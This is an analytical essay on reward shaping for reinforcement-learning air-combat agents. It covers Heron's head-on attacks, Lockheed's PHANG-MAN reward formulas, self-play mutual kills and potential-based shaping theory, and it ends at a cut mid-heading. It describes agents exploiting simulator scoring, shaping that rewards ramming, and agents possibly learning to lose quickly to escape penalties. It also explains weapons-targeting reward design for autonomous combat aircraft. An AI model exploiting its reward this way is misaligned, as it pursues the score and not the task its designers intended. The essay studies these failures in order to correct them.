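A human pilot who flew like Heron's agent would risk dying in a collision, from the opponent's fire or from the debris of a successful kill. One explanation for the agent's win is that, unlike a human pilot, it had no instinct to avoid these risks. The Center for Public Integrity wrote that the system "isn't constrained by self-preservation instincts" and took the result as a reason to monitor such systems for unintended consequences.

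But the agent fought under different conditions from those pilots train for. With perfect information, it aimed better than any opponent it met, and near misses apparently carried no penalty. Head-on attacks were therefore an excellent choice, and a more cautious agent would have won less often. In terms of the payoff inequality, the extra kills came with very few extra losses.

Banger's comments partly support both views. He said that he might not be comfortable flying into a position where he could collide with something or firing head-on, and that "the AI would exploit that". He was in no physical danger in the simulator, so it was habit that held him back. The match therefore paired an agent trained for the simulator's rules with a pilot trained for different ones, which makes it a poor measure of which fights better in general. But Banger also said that he would "love" to have an autonomous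 aircraft take that shot in combat against a single enemy.

His condition of a single enemy matters because an aircraft badly damaged in a head-on pass is in no state to fight a second opponent. Pope and colleagues likewise suggest that their more cautious agent would suit situations where self-preservation matters most. The distinction is sound, although they had an interest in drawing it because their agent had just lost to the aggressive one.

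Perfect information improved the agent's aim and also made the late break-off possible. At ten commands a second and a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, the aircraft get 150 feet closer between commands, which is more than the smallest reported miss distance. If the opponent's measured position had been slightly wrong, or if the opponent had turned the same way at the last moment, some of those near misses could have been collisions. Pilots reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to clear to the right. Neither technical account of the trials mentions such an agreement between the agents.

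The agent's head-on attacks were reckless by a pilot's standards but sensible given how it was scored. The stronger criticism is of anyone who would use the policy outside the simulator without first changing the score. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the winning agents had "some unrealistic characteristics", including perfect state information.

### Aggression in self-play

If a head-on attack works because the attacker aims better, it should work less well against an opponent who aims equally well. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2022), published two years after the trials, contains some evidence of this. The researchers trained agents to fly simulated F-16s with short-range missiles. An aircraft could shoot down an enemy inside a 30-degree cone reaching 3 kilometres ahead of it, which required far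 less precise aim than the gun in the trials. The combat reward had no shaping terms. The agent gained 100 points for shooting down the enemy and lost 100 for being shot down or breaking the altitude limits.

Chai and colleagues trained their agents in generations. The first learned to beat an aircraft that flew straight and level. Each later generation started afresh and learned to fight opponents drawn at random from all the earlier ones. The third generation won 84 percent of 64 fights against the second and 78 percent against the first. Chai and colleagues describe it as strongly aggressive, tending to point its nose at the opponent as quickly as possible. They judged this from plotted flight paths and didn't measure aggression.

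When Chai and colleagues set the third generation against itself, its aggression sometimes destroyed both aircraft. In one fight, Red started behind Blue and chased it, Blue turned sharply, and the two shot each other down. The researchers attribute this to each aircraft trying to get the other into its attack zone. In another experiment, they varied how often one of the two aircraft could change its commands. Both aircraft went down when the interval was 0.1, 0.25 or 1 second, but at 4 seconds the slower one reacted too late and went down alone.

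With equal rewards and penalties, a mutual kill probably suited Blue, which had an enemy on its tail, but Red had the advantage and should have avoided one. One likely reason it didn't is that the third generation had trained only against its predecessors, which it usually beat, and never against an opponent as quick to point its nose as it was. Heron trained its agent against a large league of varied opponents, which may have given the agent more practice against aggressive ones.

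Chai and colleagues chose these individual fights as illustrations, and at least one other fight between third-generation copies ended with only one aircraft shot down, after a long spiral. The third generation won 54 of its 64 fights against the second, but the results table lists only win rates, so it doesn't show how many of the other ten were defeats, mutual kills or fights that neither side won.

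## Shaping terms for position, aim and closure

Chai and colleagues' agents became aggressive without any shaping terms. Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin relied heavily on shaping. Their agent, PHANG-MAN (Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers), had three flying policies, each with a separate reward so that it would fight in its own style. The control-zone policy tries to get behind the opponent and stay there, and the other two are an aggressive shooter and a conservative shooter. An upper layer chose among them. The team published every term with its constants, so a reader can calculate each policy's reward for any position.

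In the formulas below, $\bar\theta$ is the track angle and $\bar\phi$ the adverse angle, each divided by 180 so that it runs from 0 to 1. Distances $d$ and heights $h$ are in feet. Most terms contain an S-shaped curve, written here as

$$S(x, a, m) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[a(m - x)]}$$

which works as a smooth switch. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes the midpoint $m$, and a larger $a$ makes the change more abrupt. The agent receives every term at every step, 50 times a second.

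### Position against aim

The control-zone policy's reward for relative position is

$$r_{\text{position}} = (\bar\theta - 2)\cdot S(\bar\phi, 18, \tfrac12) - \bar\theta + 1$$

The switch changes over as Blue crosses the line of Red's wings, where the adverse angle is 90 degrees. Behind that line, $S$ is close to 0 and the formula reduces to $1 - \bar\theta$, so Blue gets a reward of up to 1 for pointing at Red. Ahead of it, $S$ is close to 1, the two $\bar\theta$ terms cancel, and Blue gets −1 wherever it points. Most of the change happens between adverse angles of 68 and 112 degrees.

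The shooter policies don't have this term. In its place they have a penalty for poor aim:

$$r_{\text{track}} = -\bar\theta^{\,4/9}$$

The adverse angle doesn't appear in it at all. The difference shows up in the four extreme positions.

| Situation | Relative position | Track angle |
|---|---|---|
| Blue behind Red, aiming at it | +1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose | −1 | 0 |
| Red behind Blue, aiming at it | −1 | −1 |
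| Tail to tail | 0 | −1 |

The control-zone policy earns 2 more points per step, or 100 more per second, when it is behind Red than when the two aircraft are nose to nose. A shooter with perfect aim gains nothing from the change in position. Pope and colleagues say the shooters learn to attack from all sides, including head-on, because their term does not include the adverse angle.

The relative-position term also gives Blue no credit for aiming while in front of Red. Being nose to nose scores as low as having Red on Blue's tail, and Blue can improve the score only by getting back behind Red's wing line.

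The exponent of 4/9 makes the track-angle penalty steepest at small errors. The penalty is 0.10 points at 1 degree, 0.28 at 10 degrees and 0.73 at 90 degrees. With an exponent of 1, it would be less than 0.006 at 1 degree. The gun cone is so narrow that a policy whose aim stayed 3 or 4 degrees off would never score, and the exponent strengthens the incentive to correct those last few degrees.

### Closing in from behind

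The control-zone policy also earns a reward for closing the distance:

$$r_{\text{closure}} = \frac{v_c}{500}\cdot\left[1 - S(\bar\phi, 18, \tfrac12)\right]\cdot S(d, \tfrac{1}{500}, 2900)$$

Here $v_c$ is the closure rate in feet per second, which is positive when the aircraft are closing. If Blue is directly behind Red and closing at 300 feet per second, it earns 0.59 points per step at 5,000 feet, 0.09 at 2,000 and 0.01 at 1,000. The term encourages Blue to close from a distance but gives it little reason to rush in once it is within gun range.

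The middle factor, which depends on the adverse angle, matters more for head-on attacks. In a head-on approach at 1,500 feet per second, the first factor alone would give 3 points per step, as much as a successful gun shot, but the middle factor reduces this to less than 0.001. Rewarding Blue simply for getting closer would give it another reason to attack head-on.

An aircraft that closes too fast from behind can overshoot its target and end up in front of it. The too-close penalty is meant to prevent this. Pope and colleagues describe it as applying when Blue is behind Red's wing line and nearer than a minimum distance. The formula sets that distance at about 800 feet and the penalty at up to 2 points per step. They added the penalty in the second version of the control-zone policy, but also raised the rate of control inputs from 10 to 50 a second in that version, so comparing the two versions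 can't isolate the penalty's effect.

This penalty switches off when Blue is in front of Red, so it doesn't work as a general rule against collisions. Two aircraft could pass nose to nose a few feet apart without incurring it. The shooter policies don't have this term, and nothing in their reward depends on how closely they pass the opponent.

### Gun reward and exposure penalty

All three flying policies earn a reward for having Red in their sights and pay a penalty for being in Red's. Pope and colleagues call these the blue and red "gun snap" terms. As they describe them, the terms amount to

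$$r_{\text{gun}} = b(d)\cdot R_B(d)\cdot\left[1 - S(\bar\theta, 10^5, \tfrac{1}{180})\right]$$

$$r_{\text{exposure}} = -c(d)\cdot R_R(d)\cdot S(\bar\phi, 800, \tfrac{178}{180})$$

The range factor $R_B$ is $S(d, \tfrac{1}{50}, 1000)$ below 1,950 feet and $1 - S(d, \tfrac{1}{50}, 2900)$ above, so it is close to 1 between about 1,000 and 2,900 feet and close to 0 elsewhere. The penalty's range factor, $R_R$, is $S(d, \tfrac{1}{35}, 400)$ below 2,250 feet and $1 - S(d, \tfrac{1}{200}, 4100)$ above, which keeps the penalty active from about 400 to 4,100 feet.

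The weights $b$ and $c$ are both 3 for the control-zone policy and the conservative shooter. For the aggressive shooter they grow as the aircraft get closer:

$$b(d) = 2\left(\frac{2900-d}{1900}+1\right), \qquad c(d) = 2\left(\frac{4100-d}{3700}+1\right)$$

The first formula applies from 1,000 to 2,900 feet and the second from 400 to 4,100 feet. Outside those ranges the weight is 2. The table compares the results with the damage the simulated gun does, assuming the shooting aircraft has perfect aim.

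| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Gun reward, conservative | Gun reward, aggressive | Exposure, conservative | Exposure, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.84 | −3.73 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −3.00 | −3.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.00 | −3.00 | −3.68 |
| 1,200 | 0.72 | 2.95 | 3.72 | −3.00 | −3.57 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 2.95 | −3.00 | −3.14 |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 2.42 | −3.00 | −2.86 |
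| 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −2.99 | −2.58 |
| 3,500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.86 | −2.21 |

The gun reward falls to zero by 500 feet, where the damage rate peaks. In a full head-on pass, 36 percent of the damage occurs between 1,000 and 500 feet, and the policies earn almost no reward for it. The aggressive shooter's reward peaks at about 1,200 feet.

The reward is too large at longer distances for the damage done. A step at 2,500 feet does less than a third of the damage of a step at 1,200 feet, but it earns the conservative shooter slightly more reward and the aggressive shooter about two thirds as much. This may be one reason Lockheed's shots in the final did less damage on average than Heron's, though Pope and colleagues don't report retraining the agent with a reward proportional to damage.

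The exposure penalty covers a larger region than the real danger, which encourages a policy to dodge early. It starts more than 1,000 feet beyond the range at which Red's gun can do damage, and it applies when Red's nose is within about 2 degrees of Blue, twice the angle at which the gun hits. According to Pope and colleagues, the conservative shooter avoids Red's aim equally at all distances, so it evades more persistently. The aggressive shooter does less to avoid distant shots.

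Because the ranges differ, an even exchange scores as a loss for the agent. Suppose Blue and Red fly at each other from 5,000 feet, closing at 1,500 feet per second and aiming perfectly until they meet. Each does the same damage in the simulator, but the conservative shooter gains about 190 points for its own shots and loses about 370 for exposure. The aggressive shooter's totals are nearly the same. If Red never points its nose within about 3 degrees of Blue, the shooter keeps all 190 points. The exposure penalty therefore discourages head-on attacks only against accurate opponents.

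The last shared term keeps the aircraft above the hard deck:

$$r_{\text{deck}} = -4\cdot\left[1 - S(h, \tfrac{1}{20}, 1300)\right]$$

The penalty is negligible at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost the full 4 points at 1,200, which is still 200 feet above the hard deck. No flying policy can get more than about 3.7 points per step for a gun shot, so a policy that chases a target that low loses more points than it gains from the shot.

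### Formulas that contradict their description

In the accepted manuscript of Pope and colleagues' 2023 paper, the formulas for two of these terms contradict the text. The exposure penalty has a negative weight (−3 for the control-zone policy), and the formula puts another minus sign in front of it. The signs cancel, so Blue would gain 3 points for every step it spent in Red's sights. At 1,500 feet, the control-zone policy would then get 5 points for a nose-to-nose position, more than for sitting safely behind Red and shooting.

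The manuscript gives the too-close penalty as

$$r_{\text{too close}} = -2\cdot\left[1 - S(\bar\phi, 18, \tfrac12)\right]\cdot S(d, \tfrac{1}{50}, 800)$$

The last factor is close to 1 at distances above 800 feet and close to 0 below. As written, the formula penalises a pursuer for staying more than 800 feet away, and the pursuer can avoid the penalty by moving closer. Replacing the factor with $1 - S(d, \tfrac{1}{50}, 800)$ would give the behaviour described in the text.

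These are probably errors in the printed equations, not in the program that trained the agent. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the same terms without formulas, and also treats exposure and excessive closeness as penalties. The policies' behaviour supports this reading, since an agent rewarded for being shot at would be unlikely to have learned to evade.

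The closure term's formula also differs from its description, though less obviously. Both papers say that the term also penalises Blue when Red closes in from behind, but the middle factor of the formula is almost 0 in that position. The program may have included a second half that the equation lacks, or the description may overstate what the term does. If the equation is right, the reward gives a pursued control-zone policy no incentive to keep its distance from Red until Red's nose comes within 2 degrees.

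### The whole reward in a head-on position

Adding up the terms shows how much the change from relative position to track angle matters. The table assumes a distance of 1,500 feet, a safe altitude and the signs that Pope and colleagues describe. Blue aims perfectly in the first three rows, and the two aircraft fly at the same speed in the first and last rows.

| Situation | Control zone | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter |
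|---|---|---|---|
| Blue behind Red | +4.0 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Nose to nose, Red's aim 5° off | +2.0 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Nose to nose, Red aims perfectly | −1.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Red behind Blue and aiming | −4.0 | −4.4 | −4.0 |

If Red's aim is slightly off, the shooter policies earn as much in front of Red as behind it. Their reward therefore doesn't encourage them to manoeuvre behind Red, even though Red needs to turn only a few degrees to start shooting back. The control-zone policy loses half its reward when it is in front of Red in the same situation.

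If both aircraft aim perfectly, the shooters roughly break even at this distance, while the control-zone policy loses a point per step. The substitution therefore removes the penalty for attacking from the front and leaves only a penalty for being aimed at, which depends on the opponent's skill. A policy that trains mostly against opponents with poor aim will rarely incur this penalty and will learn that head-on attacks carry little risk.

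The last two rows also show that turning to face a pursuer improves the aggressive shooter's score by 4.5 points per step and the control-zone policy's by 3. All the policies have an incentive to turn and fight, even though this can lead to a mutual kill.

Pope and colleagues report that, as these numbers suggest, the aggressive shooter did better than the others from head-to-head offensive positions, and the control-zone policy did better from neutral ones. Some of the difference in style may come from the training fights, which differed as well as the rewards. The shooters started every training fight with one aircraft already in the other's cone, and had ten times the normal health, while half of the control-zone policy's fights started from random positions.

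The same substitution took place in the upper layer. For the first six versions of the agent, the upper layer's reward contained a penalty of $-\bar\phi$, which costs Blue a full point per step nose to nose and nothing directly behind Red. From the seventh version on, including the one that entered the competition, most versions used the track angle instead:

$$r_{\text{upper}} = -\bar\theta + r_{\text{gun}} + r_{\text{exposure}} + r_{\text{deck}}$$

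with $b = c = 5$. Perfectly aimed and nose to nose at 1,500 feet, the upper layer now scores 0. Pope and colleagues say that the two large gun terms resemble the simulator's damage calculation and so keep the agent's strategy in line with the competition's scoring. The resemblance is loose, because a constant weight of 5 makes a shot at 2,500 feet worth as much as one at 1,200.

### No term for the kill or the loss

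None of these rewards contains the $K$ or $D$ of the earlier payoff calculation. The agent gains points for each step in which it has Red in its sights and loses points for each step in which it is in Red's sights, with no extra reward when Red is destroyed and no extra penalty when the agent is. In 2021, Pope and colleagues listed the missing reward for using up the opponent's health among the likely reasons why their agent gave away fights it had nearly won. Without a reward for finishing, the agent has no particular incentive to press on when Red has 5 percent of its health left.

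Their two papers also define the environment's native score differently. The 2021 paper defines it as the opponent's damage averaged over the fight, provided the agent's own damage stays below 1, and as 0 if the agent is destroyed. The 2023 formula doesn't have this condition. If the earlier formula is correct and applies to the fight as a whole, a mutual kill scored 0 and the native score did not favour trading one aircraft for another, contrary to what the later formula implies. Damage short of destruction still did not lower the agent's score, so a head-on attack that Blue survived with 1 percent of its health scored as well as one in which it took no damage. The 2021 paper also states that each aircraft started with a health of 1, the value assumed in the earlier calculation of a head-on pass.

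### Recent rewards for aim and distance

Several newer reward functions leave out the opponent's tail angle, as the shooters' track-angle term does. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), which trains teams of aircraft to cooperate, uses the dense term

$$r_{\text{adv}} = \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cdot e^{-d/D_{\max}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle in radians between the agent's direction of flight and its nearest enemy, and $D_{\max}$ is the maximum engagement range. At half that range, an agent flying straight at an enemy earns 0.61 whether it is behind the enemy or in front of it. The reward keeps growing as the distance shrinks and would reach its maximum of 1 at the point of collision. Separate terms penalise the loss of an aircraft and an approaching missile, so the agent does have reasons to be careful, but they don't come from the positional reward. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement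 Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* also builds its positional reward from the track angle and distance.

There is a serious argument for leaving out the tail angle. *Research on UCAV Maneuvering Decision Method Based on Heuristic Reinforcement Learning*, on uncrewed combat aircraft, notes that modern short-range missiles can hit a target from any direction. If Blue's missiles also outrange Red's, Blue will meet the firing conditions first in a head-on encounter, so the angle reward can ignore which way Red is pointing. The argument depends on this range advantage. When equally armed aircraft approach head-on, both reach firing position at about the same time, and a reward that ignores Red's heading doesn't show the agent that Red can also fire.

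The agent in *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* carries short-range missiles as well as a gun, but its shaping still rewards a pursuit position behind the opponent. The weapon alone therefore doesn't determine the shaping term, which also depends on whether the designer wants the agent to stay out of the opponent's reach.

Rewards for real flight need terms that none of the PHANG-MAN policies had. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) lists the reward coefficients for a policy that its developers flew on a real aircraft. Progress towards the target has a weight of 1.0, and keeping the target centred in the camera has a weight of 0.4. The penalties have larger weights, 1.5 for jerky control inputs and 2.0 for excessive angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The reward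 also includes a parameter for safe closing speed, set at 10 metres per second (about 33 feet per second). PHANG-MAN's closure term has no such reference speed and grows in proportion to the closure rate.

### Coupling the terms and learning their weights

When a reward adds a term for angle to a term for distance, the agent can collect one while neglecting the other. An aircraft that is close to its opponent but pointing the wrong way still earns the distance reward. The designer also has to choose fixed weights for the two terms, and weights that work at long range may be wrong up close.

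Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An air combat maneuver decision-making approach using coupled reward*, address this by coupling the reward's weights so that angle and distance act together. They compared this reward with conventional fixed-weight rewards in the same training framework, in which the agent competes against opponents with individual styles. The coupled reward raised average reward by 6.3 percent in fixed scenarios and by 22.8 percent in changeable ones. The larger gain in changeable scenarios makes sense if fixed weights suit only some situations.

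Average reward is a weak measure for comparing reward functions, though. The comparison is meaningful only if both agents are scored the same way, and even then a higher average doesn't show whether the agent won more fights or lost fewer aircraft. Coupling reward terms also doesn't determine how the agent should treat a head-on position. The dense term in *DRG-MAPPO* multiplies angle by distance but gives the same reward in front of the enemy as behind. PHANG-MAN's closure term combines the closure rate with distance and the adverse angle, and the adverse angle removes the reward for closing head-on.

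*A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat* proposes learning the weights of the dense terms. The method compares stretches of combat, treats the one with the higher total discounted sparse reward as preferable, and adjusts the weights so that the dense rewards fit those preferences. This removes some guesswork but makes the sparse reward even more important. If the sparse reward counts kills and ignores the agent's own losses, the learned weights will favour whatever leads to kills, including head-on attacks.

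### Zero-sum shaping in a Milan thesis

A master's thesis from Milan shows what happens to positional shaping when the designer makes it strictly competitive. Greco, in *ACE* (2026), wrote two rewards for a dogfight between simulated F-16s. The zero-sum version calculates a score $s$ for each aircraft's situation and rewards the difference:

$$\text{adv} = \tanh\big(\alpha\,(s_0 - s_1)\big)$$

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. At each step, one aircraft receives this result and the other receives its negative. A kill adds a fixed bonus for the winner and takes the same amount from the loser. If the aircraft shoot each other down, or both crash, each gets 0.

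If the two aircraft are nose to nose and equally well placed, their scores are equal and the difference is 0. Any zero-sum reward can favor the aircraft with the advantage, but it can't penalize both sides at once, so it can't discourage two equal opponents from flying at each other. PHANG-MAN's relative-position term can discourage this because it isn't zero-sum. Each aircraft gets −1 when they are nose to nose, while in the other three extreme positions their scores add up to 0.

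Greco's non-zero-sum version has separate terms for engagement and safety. The engagement part rewards good geometry (distance, position and aim), closing in, having the opponent in the weapons engagement zone, and hits and kills. It penalizes being in the opponent's zone. A variable factor scales the engagement part but not the other penalties, which are for unsafe altitude, taking damage, being destroyed, straying too far from the fight, using up time and flying inverted. Unlike the PHANG-MAN rewards, this one accounts for both killing the opponent and being destroyed.

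Greco used the non-zero-sum version for the main dogfight experiment because it had given agents a more effective learning signal in earlier trials. Two agents learned by fighting frozen copies of each other, without a curriculum or demonstrations. As training went on, they reached firing positions more often and scored kills from some of them. In ten evaluation fights, one agent landed an average of 15.0 shots and the other 1.7.

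Greco sees it as the main limitation that one agent came to dominate and the other never learned to counter it. The result shows that this combination of terms can produce an agent that attacks effectively, at least against that opponent. But both agents trained under the same reward, so the shot counts can't show which terms were responsible. They also don't show how many of the ten fights ended in a mutual kill. The dominant agent's average reward was only 0.08 despite its lead in shots, while the other's was −0.85.

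## How shaping can change what the agent pursues

Designers add shaping terms to help an agent find the best way to fight. They seldom mean to change which way of fighting is best, but rewards for position, aim or closure can easily do that, because training maximises the sum of all the rewards, including those meant only as guidance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

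### Paying for progress

The designer gives every state of the fight a score, called its potential and written $\Phi$. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before the step, $s'$ the state after it and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Roughly speaking, the agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it slips back to a worse one. This is potential-based shaping.

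The proof consists of adding up the payments. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does this for a fight of $N$ steps with an ordinary discounted total of $G$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice with the same discount, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ shifts every policy's score by the same amount. If the fight never ended, the other term would shrink to zero, and the policies would keep their original ranking.

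If the potential is minus the distance to Red in thousands of feet, and there is no discounting, Blue gains 4 points by closing from 10,000 feet to 6,000. If it then falls back to 9,000 feet and closes to 6,000 again, it loses 3 points and regains them, so the detour adds nothing to its total.

A term that rewards Blue for being in a good position, rather than for getting there, has no such balance. Grześ recalls that early experimenters found agents repeatedly returning to a rewarded area when they were not penalized for leaving it. In a dogfight, Blue could similarly sit behind Red and collect the positional reward without ever finishing the fight. At a discount factor of 0.99, one point per step (the most that PHANG-MAN's control-zone policy could earn for position) has a discounted total of up to 100 points. If Blue could hold its position indefinitely, a kill that ended the fight would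 have to earn more than that to be worth taking.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any added reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy look best. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless. Some positional terms may also be harmless in a given simulator, but the designer has to check. Ng and his colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to terms that weren't potential-based, and found that potentials based on distance or on subgoals could shorten training substantially.

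Leaving out the discount factor is an easy way to lose the guarantee. A designer might reward Blue for each foot by which the distance shrinks, which is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. This differs from the safe formula by $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$ at every step. With the distance potential and $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is a penalty of 0.1 points per step at 10,000 feet and 0.03 at 3,000. The penalty is small, but an agent that expects to spend a long time at 10,000 feet can gain up to 10 points by ending the fight.

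### A bonus for ramming

The state in which a fight ends depends on what the agent did, so the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can reward one ending more than another.

Suppose Blue and Red start 10,000 feet apart, with the same distance potential and no discounting. If Blue flies into Red, the final distance is zero, and the shaping adds $0 - (-10) = 10$ points over the whole fight. If Blue shoots Red down from 3,000 feet, it adds $-3 + 10 = 7$. The designer wanted to encourage Blue to close in, but the shaping also gives Blue 3 more points for ramming Red than for shooting it down from that distance.

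Grześ gives a more extreme example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the second ending at any discount factor above about 0.1.

His remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. In the dogfight, Blue then receives 3 points on the last step when it shoots Red down from 3,000 feet, which brings the shaping total to 10, the same as for a collision. Blue would receive the same 3 points if Red shot it down at that distance. Shaping therefore adds exactly 10 points to every fight that starts at 10,000 feet, however it ends, so the ordinary reward alone determines which ending is best.

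The correction matters in self-play, where both aircraft learn from the same reward function. Suppose the ordinary reward is zero-sum, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a collision. The table shows these scores with the shaping added.

| How the fight ends | Final potential as defined: Blue, Red | Final potential set to zero: Blue, Red |
|---|---|---|
| Blue shoots Red down from 3,000 feet | 8, 6 | 11, 9 |
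| The two aircraft collide | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

With the uncorrected potential, even the winner prefers to collide, which defeats the purpose of the zero-sum scoring. With the correction, Blue prefers the gun kill by one point, but Red still prefers the collision by one point, as it would without shaping. Potential-based shaping preserves the incentives in the original reward, including a losing aircraft's incentive to collide with its opponent.

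Two other groups had already extended the theorem to games. They showed that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes Nash equilibria, even if each player has a different potential. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Grześ shows that this result also depends on the potential of the final states. In a small coordination game, he gives a large potential to an outcome in which the players lose 10 points, and the strategies that lead them there become a new equilibrium. A collision between two agents that use the uncorrected distance potential has the same structure.

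Grześ suggested in 2010 that the shaping reward be withheld on the last step, but later found that this only moves the problem one step back. An aircraft about to ram would already have collected nearly 10 points on its approach, compared with 7 for one about to shoot from 3,000 feet.

The rule also applies to fights that end because time runs out. If a simulator stops a fight after 300 seconds, the aircraft's state at that moment is final and needs a potential of zero. Otherwise Blue gains by being close to Red when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential if the fight continues.

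Discounting makes the ramming bonus hard to notice. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and 50 steps a second, a 3-point bonus is worth about 0.02 points when it is ten seconds away and 1.8 when it is one second away. An agent might therefore manoeuvre sensibly for most of the fight and turn into its opponent only at the end. How much harm this does depends on the other rewards, since 3 points is large compared with a victory reward of 1 but small compared with one of 100.

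### When death stops a penalty

Shaping can also make death attractive without any bonus for it. Suppose Blue loses 0.5 points at every step it spends in a bad position and sees no way out. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties still to come are worth

$$-\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = -50$$

Carrying on would lose Blue 50 points. If being shot down ends the fight with a penalty of 20, Blue scores 30 points more by dying at once. An immediate death is better than carrying on for any loss penalty $D$ below 50. A mutual kill also earns the reward $K$ for destroying the enemy, so it is better for any $D$ below $K + 50$.

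This matters even if Blue expects the penalties to last only a little longer, because at 50 steps a second, each additional second subtracts about 20 points. The effect depends on Blue expecting the penalties to continue, which is most likely when it is losing or has learned very little. A skilled agent that expects to escape and win has a reason to keep flying.

A longer horizon makes the problem worse. The same steady penalty adds up to −125 at a discount factor of 0.996 and −250 at 0.998. Designers might raise the discount factor so that a distant death counts for more, but when the reward includes many steady penalties, this also increases the total penalty the agent avoids by dying. The penalty for being shot down would then have to increase too.

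Rewards made mostly of penalties should be especially prone to this. That is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result, but published formulas illustrate how it could happen. In PHANG-MAN's shooter policies, every term except the reward for gun shots is a penalty, and none penalizes being destroyed. With Red behind it and aiming perfectly at 1,500 feet, the aggressive shooter lost about 4.4 points per step, and being shot down would have stopped the losses without adding a penalty. Pope and colleagues don't report agents trying to get shot down. Their policies could also reduce the penalties by evading or turning to fight, and presumably learned to do so.

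Adding a constant to every step of such a reward until most of the values are positive replaces the incentive to end the fight early with an incentive to prolong it. Potential-based terms with a final potential of zero create neither incentive, because their total doesn't depend on how long the fight lasts.

### Full guidance, no guidance and guidance that fades

*Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly a dense reward can interfere with the task it is supposed to help with. The experiment simulated small uncrewed aircraft in three dimensions. An aircraft won by getting between 200 and 3,000 metres from its opponent with both its track angle and its adverse angle below 60 degrees, which meant being behind the opponent and pointing roughly at it. It lost if its opponent did the same, or if it broke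 the limits on altitude, speed or g-load. Since two aircraft can't be behind each other, neither a head-on win nor a mutual kill by weapons was possible. The experiment is therefore about shaping in general, not mutual destruction.

The team trained three agents with the same algorithm. The first received a sparse reward for the result and a penalty per step to discourage delay. The second also received a dense reward for angles and distance. The third started with the full dense reward, which the team then removed in 100 small reductions, each made once training had levelled off. The title refers to homotopy, the mathematical term for a continuous change from one problem into another.

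In the easier of two tasks, the opponent flew straight and level. After 50,000 training episodes, Zhu and colleagues ran 10,000 test fights from each of four starting positions. The figures are the percentages of these fights that the agent won.

| Starting position | Sparse reward only | Sparse plus dense | Dense reward faded out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Head-on | 73.3 | 7.4 | 99.9 |
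| Neutral | 100 | 3.7 | 100 |
| Opponent behind | 6.6 | 0 | 98.4 |

The agent with permanent guidance did worse than the agent with none, except when it started behind the opponent. From that position it won in 37.9 seconds on average, faster than either of the other agents. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the dense reward biased training away from the real task.

Their formula suggests two ways this could have happened. The dense reward is never positive. It penalises bad angles at any distance and adds a distance penalty only within 3,000 metres, so as printed, the agent's penalty jumps when it comes into range, which it must do to win.

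The other possibility is that the permanently guided agent learned to lose quickly because defeat ended its penalties. In fights that began with the opponent behind it, the agent never won, and the fights lasted 26 seconds on average. The sparse agent's fights from the same position averaged 45 seconds, so the time limit must have been at least that long, and many of the guided agent's fights must have ended early in defeat. With the discount factor of 0.996, a penalty that continued indefinitely would add up to 250 times its size per step. These results are consistent with the agent learning to lose quickly, but they don't establish it, because an agent that had never learned to fly well from that position would also lose quickly.

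The 10,000 fights also test a narrow range of conditions. All the fights in each row of the table start from the same position, with the aircraft about 7.1 kilometres apart. In training, the aircraft started 4 to 6 kilometres apart, so some of the failures may reflect poor performance outside the training conditions.

In the harder task, the agents learned by self-play, and each pair then fought 100,000 times. Counting only fights with a winner, the agent with fading guidance won an average of 67.4 percent against the other two. Between a third and a half of its fights against the sparse agent were draws, and it won 41 to 43 percent of all fights in that pairing. The permanently guided agent, which had done badly in the easier task, beat the sparse agent in about 60 percent of the fights that had a winner. Zhu and colleagues call the permanently guided agent's reward unsuited to confrontations,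 but in their results the same dense terms that hurt in the easier task helped in this one.

Fading has a clear advantage over permanent shaping because the last stage of training uses only the sparse reward. The dense terms can still influence the result by leading the agent early on to a style of fighting that it may never move far from. Zhu and colleagues prove that the method follows a path to the solution of the original problem, but the proof assumes that the path is smooth and that training solves each stage closely enough. Neither condition is guaranteed with a neural network.

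### More wins from a lower score

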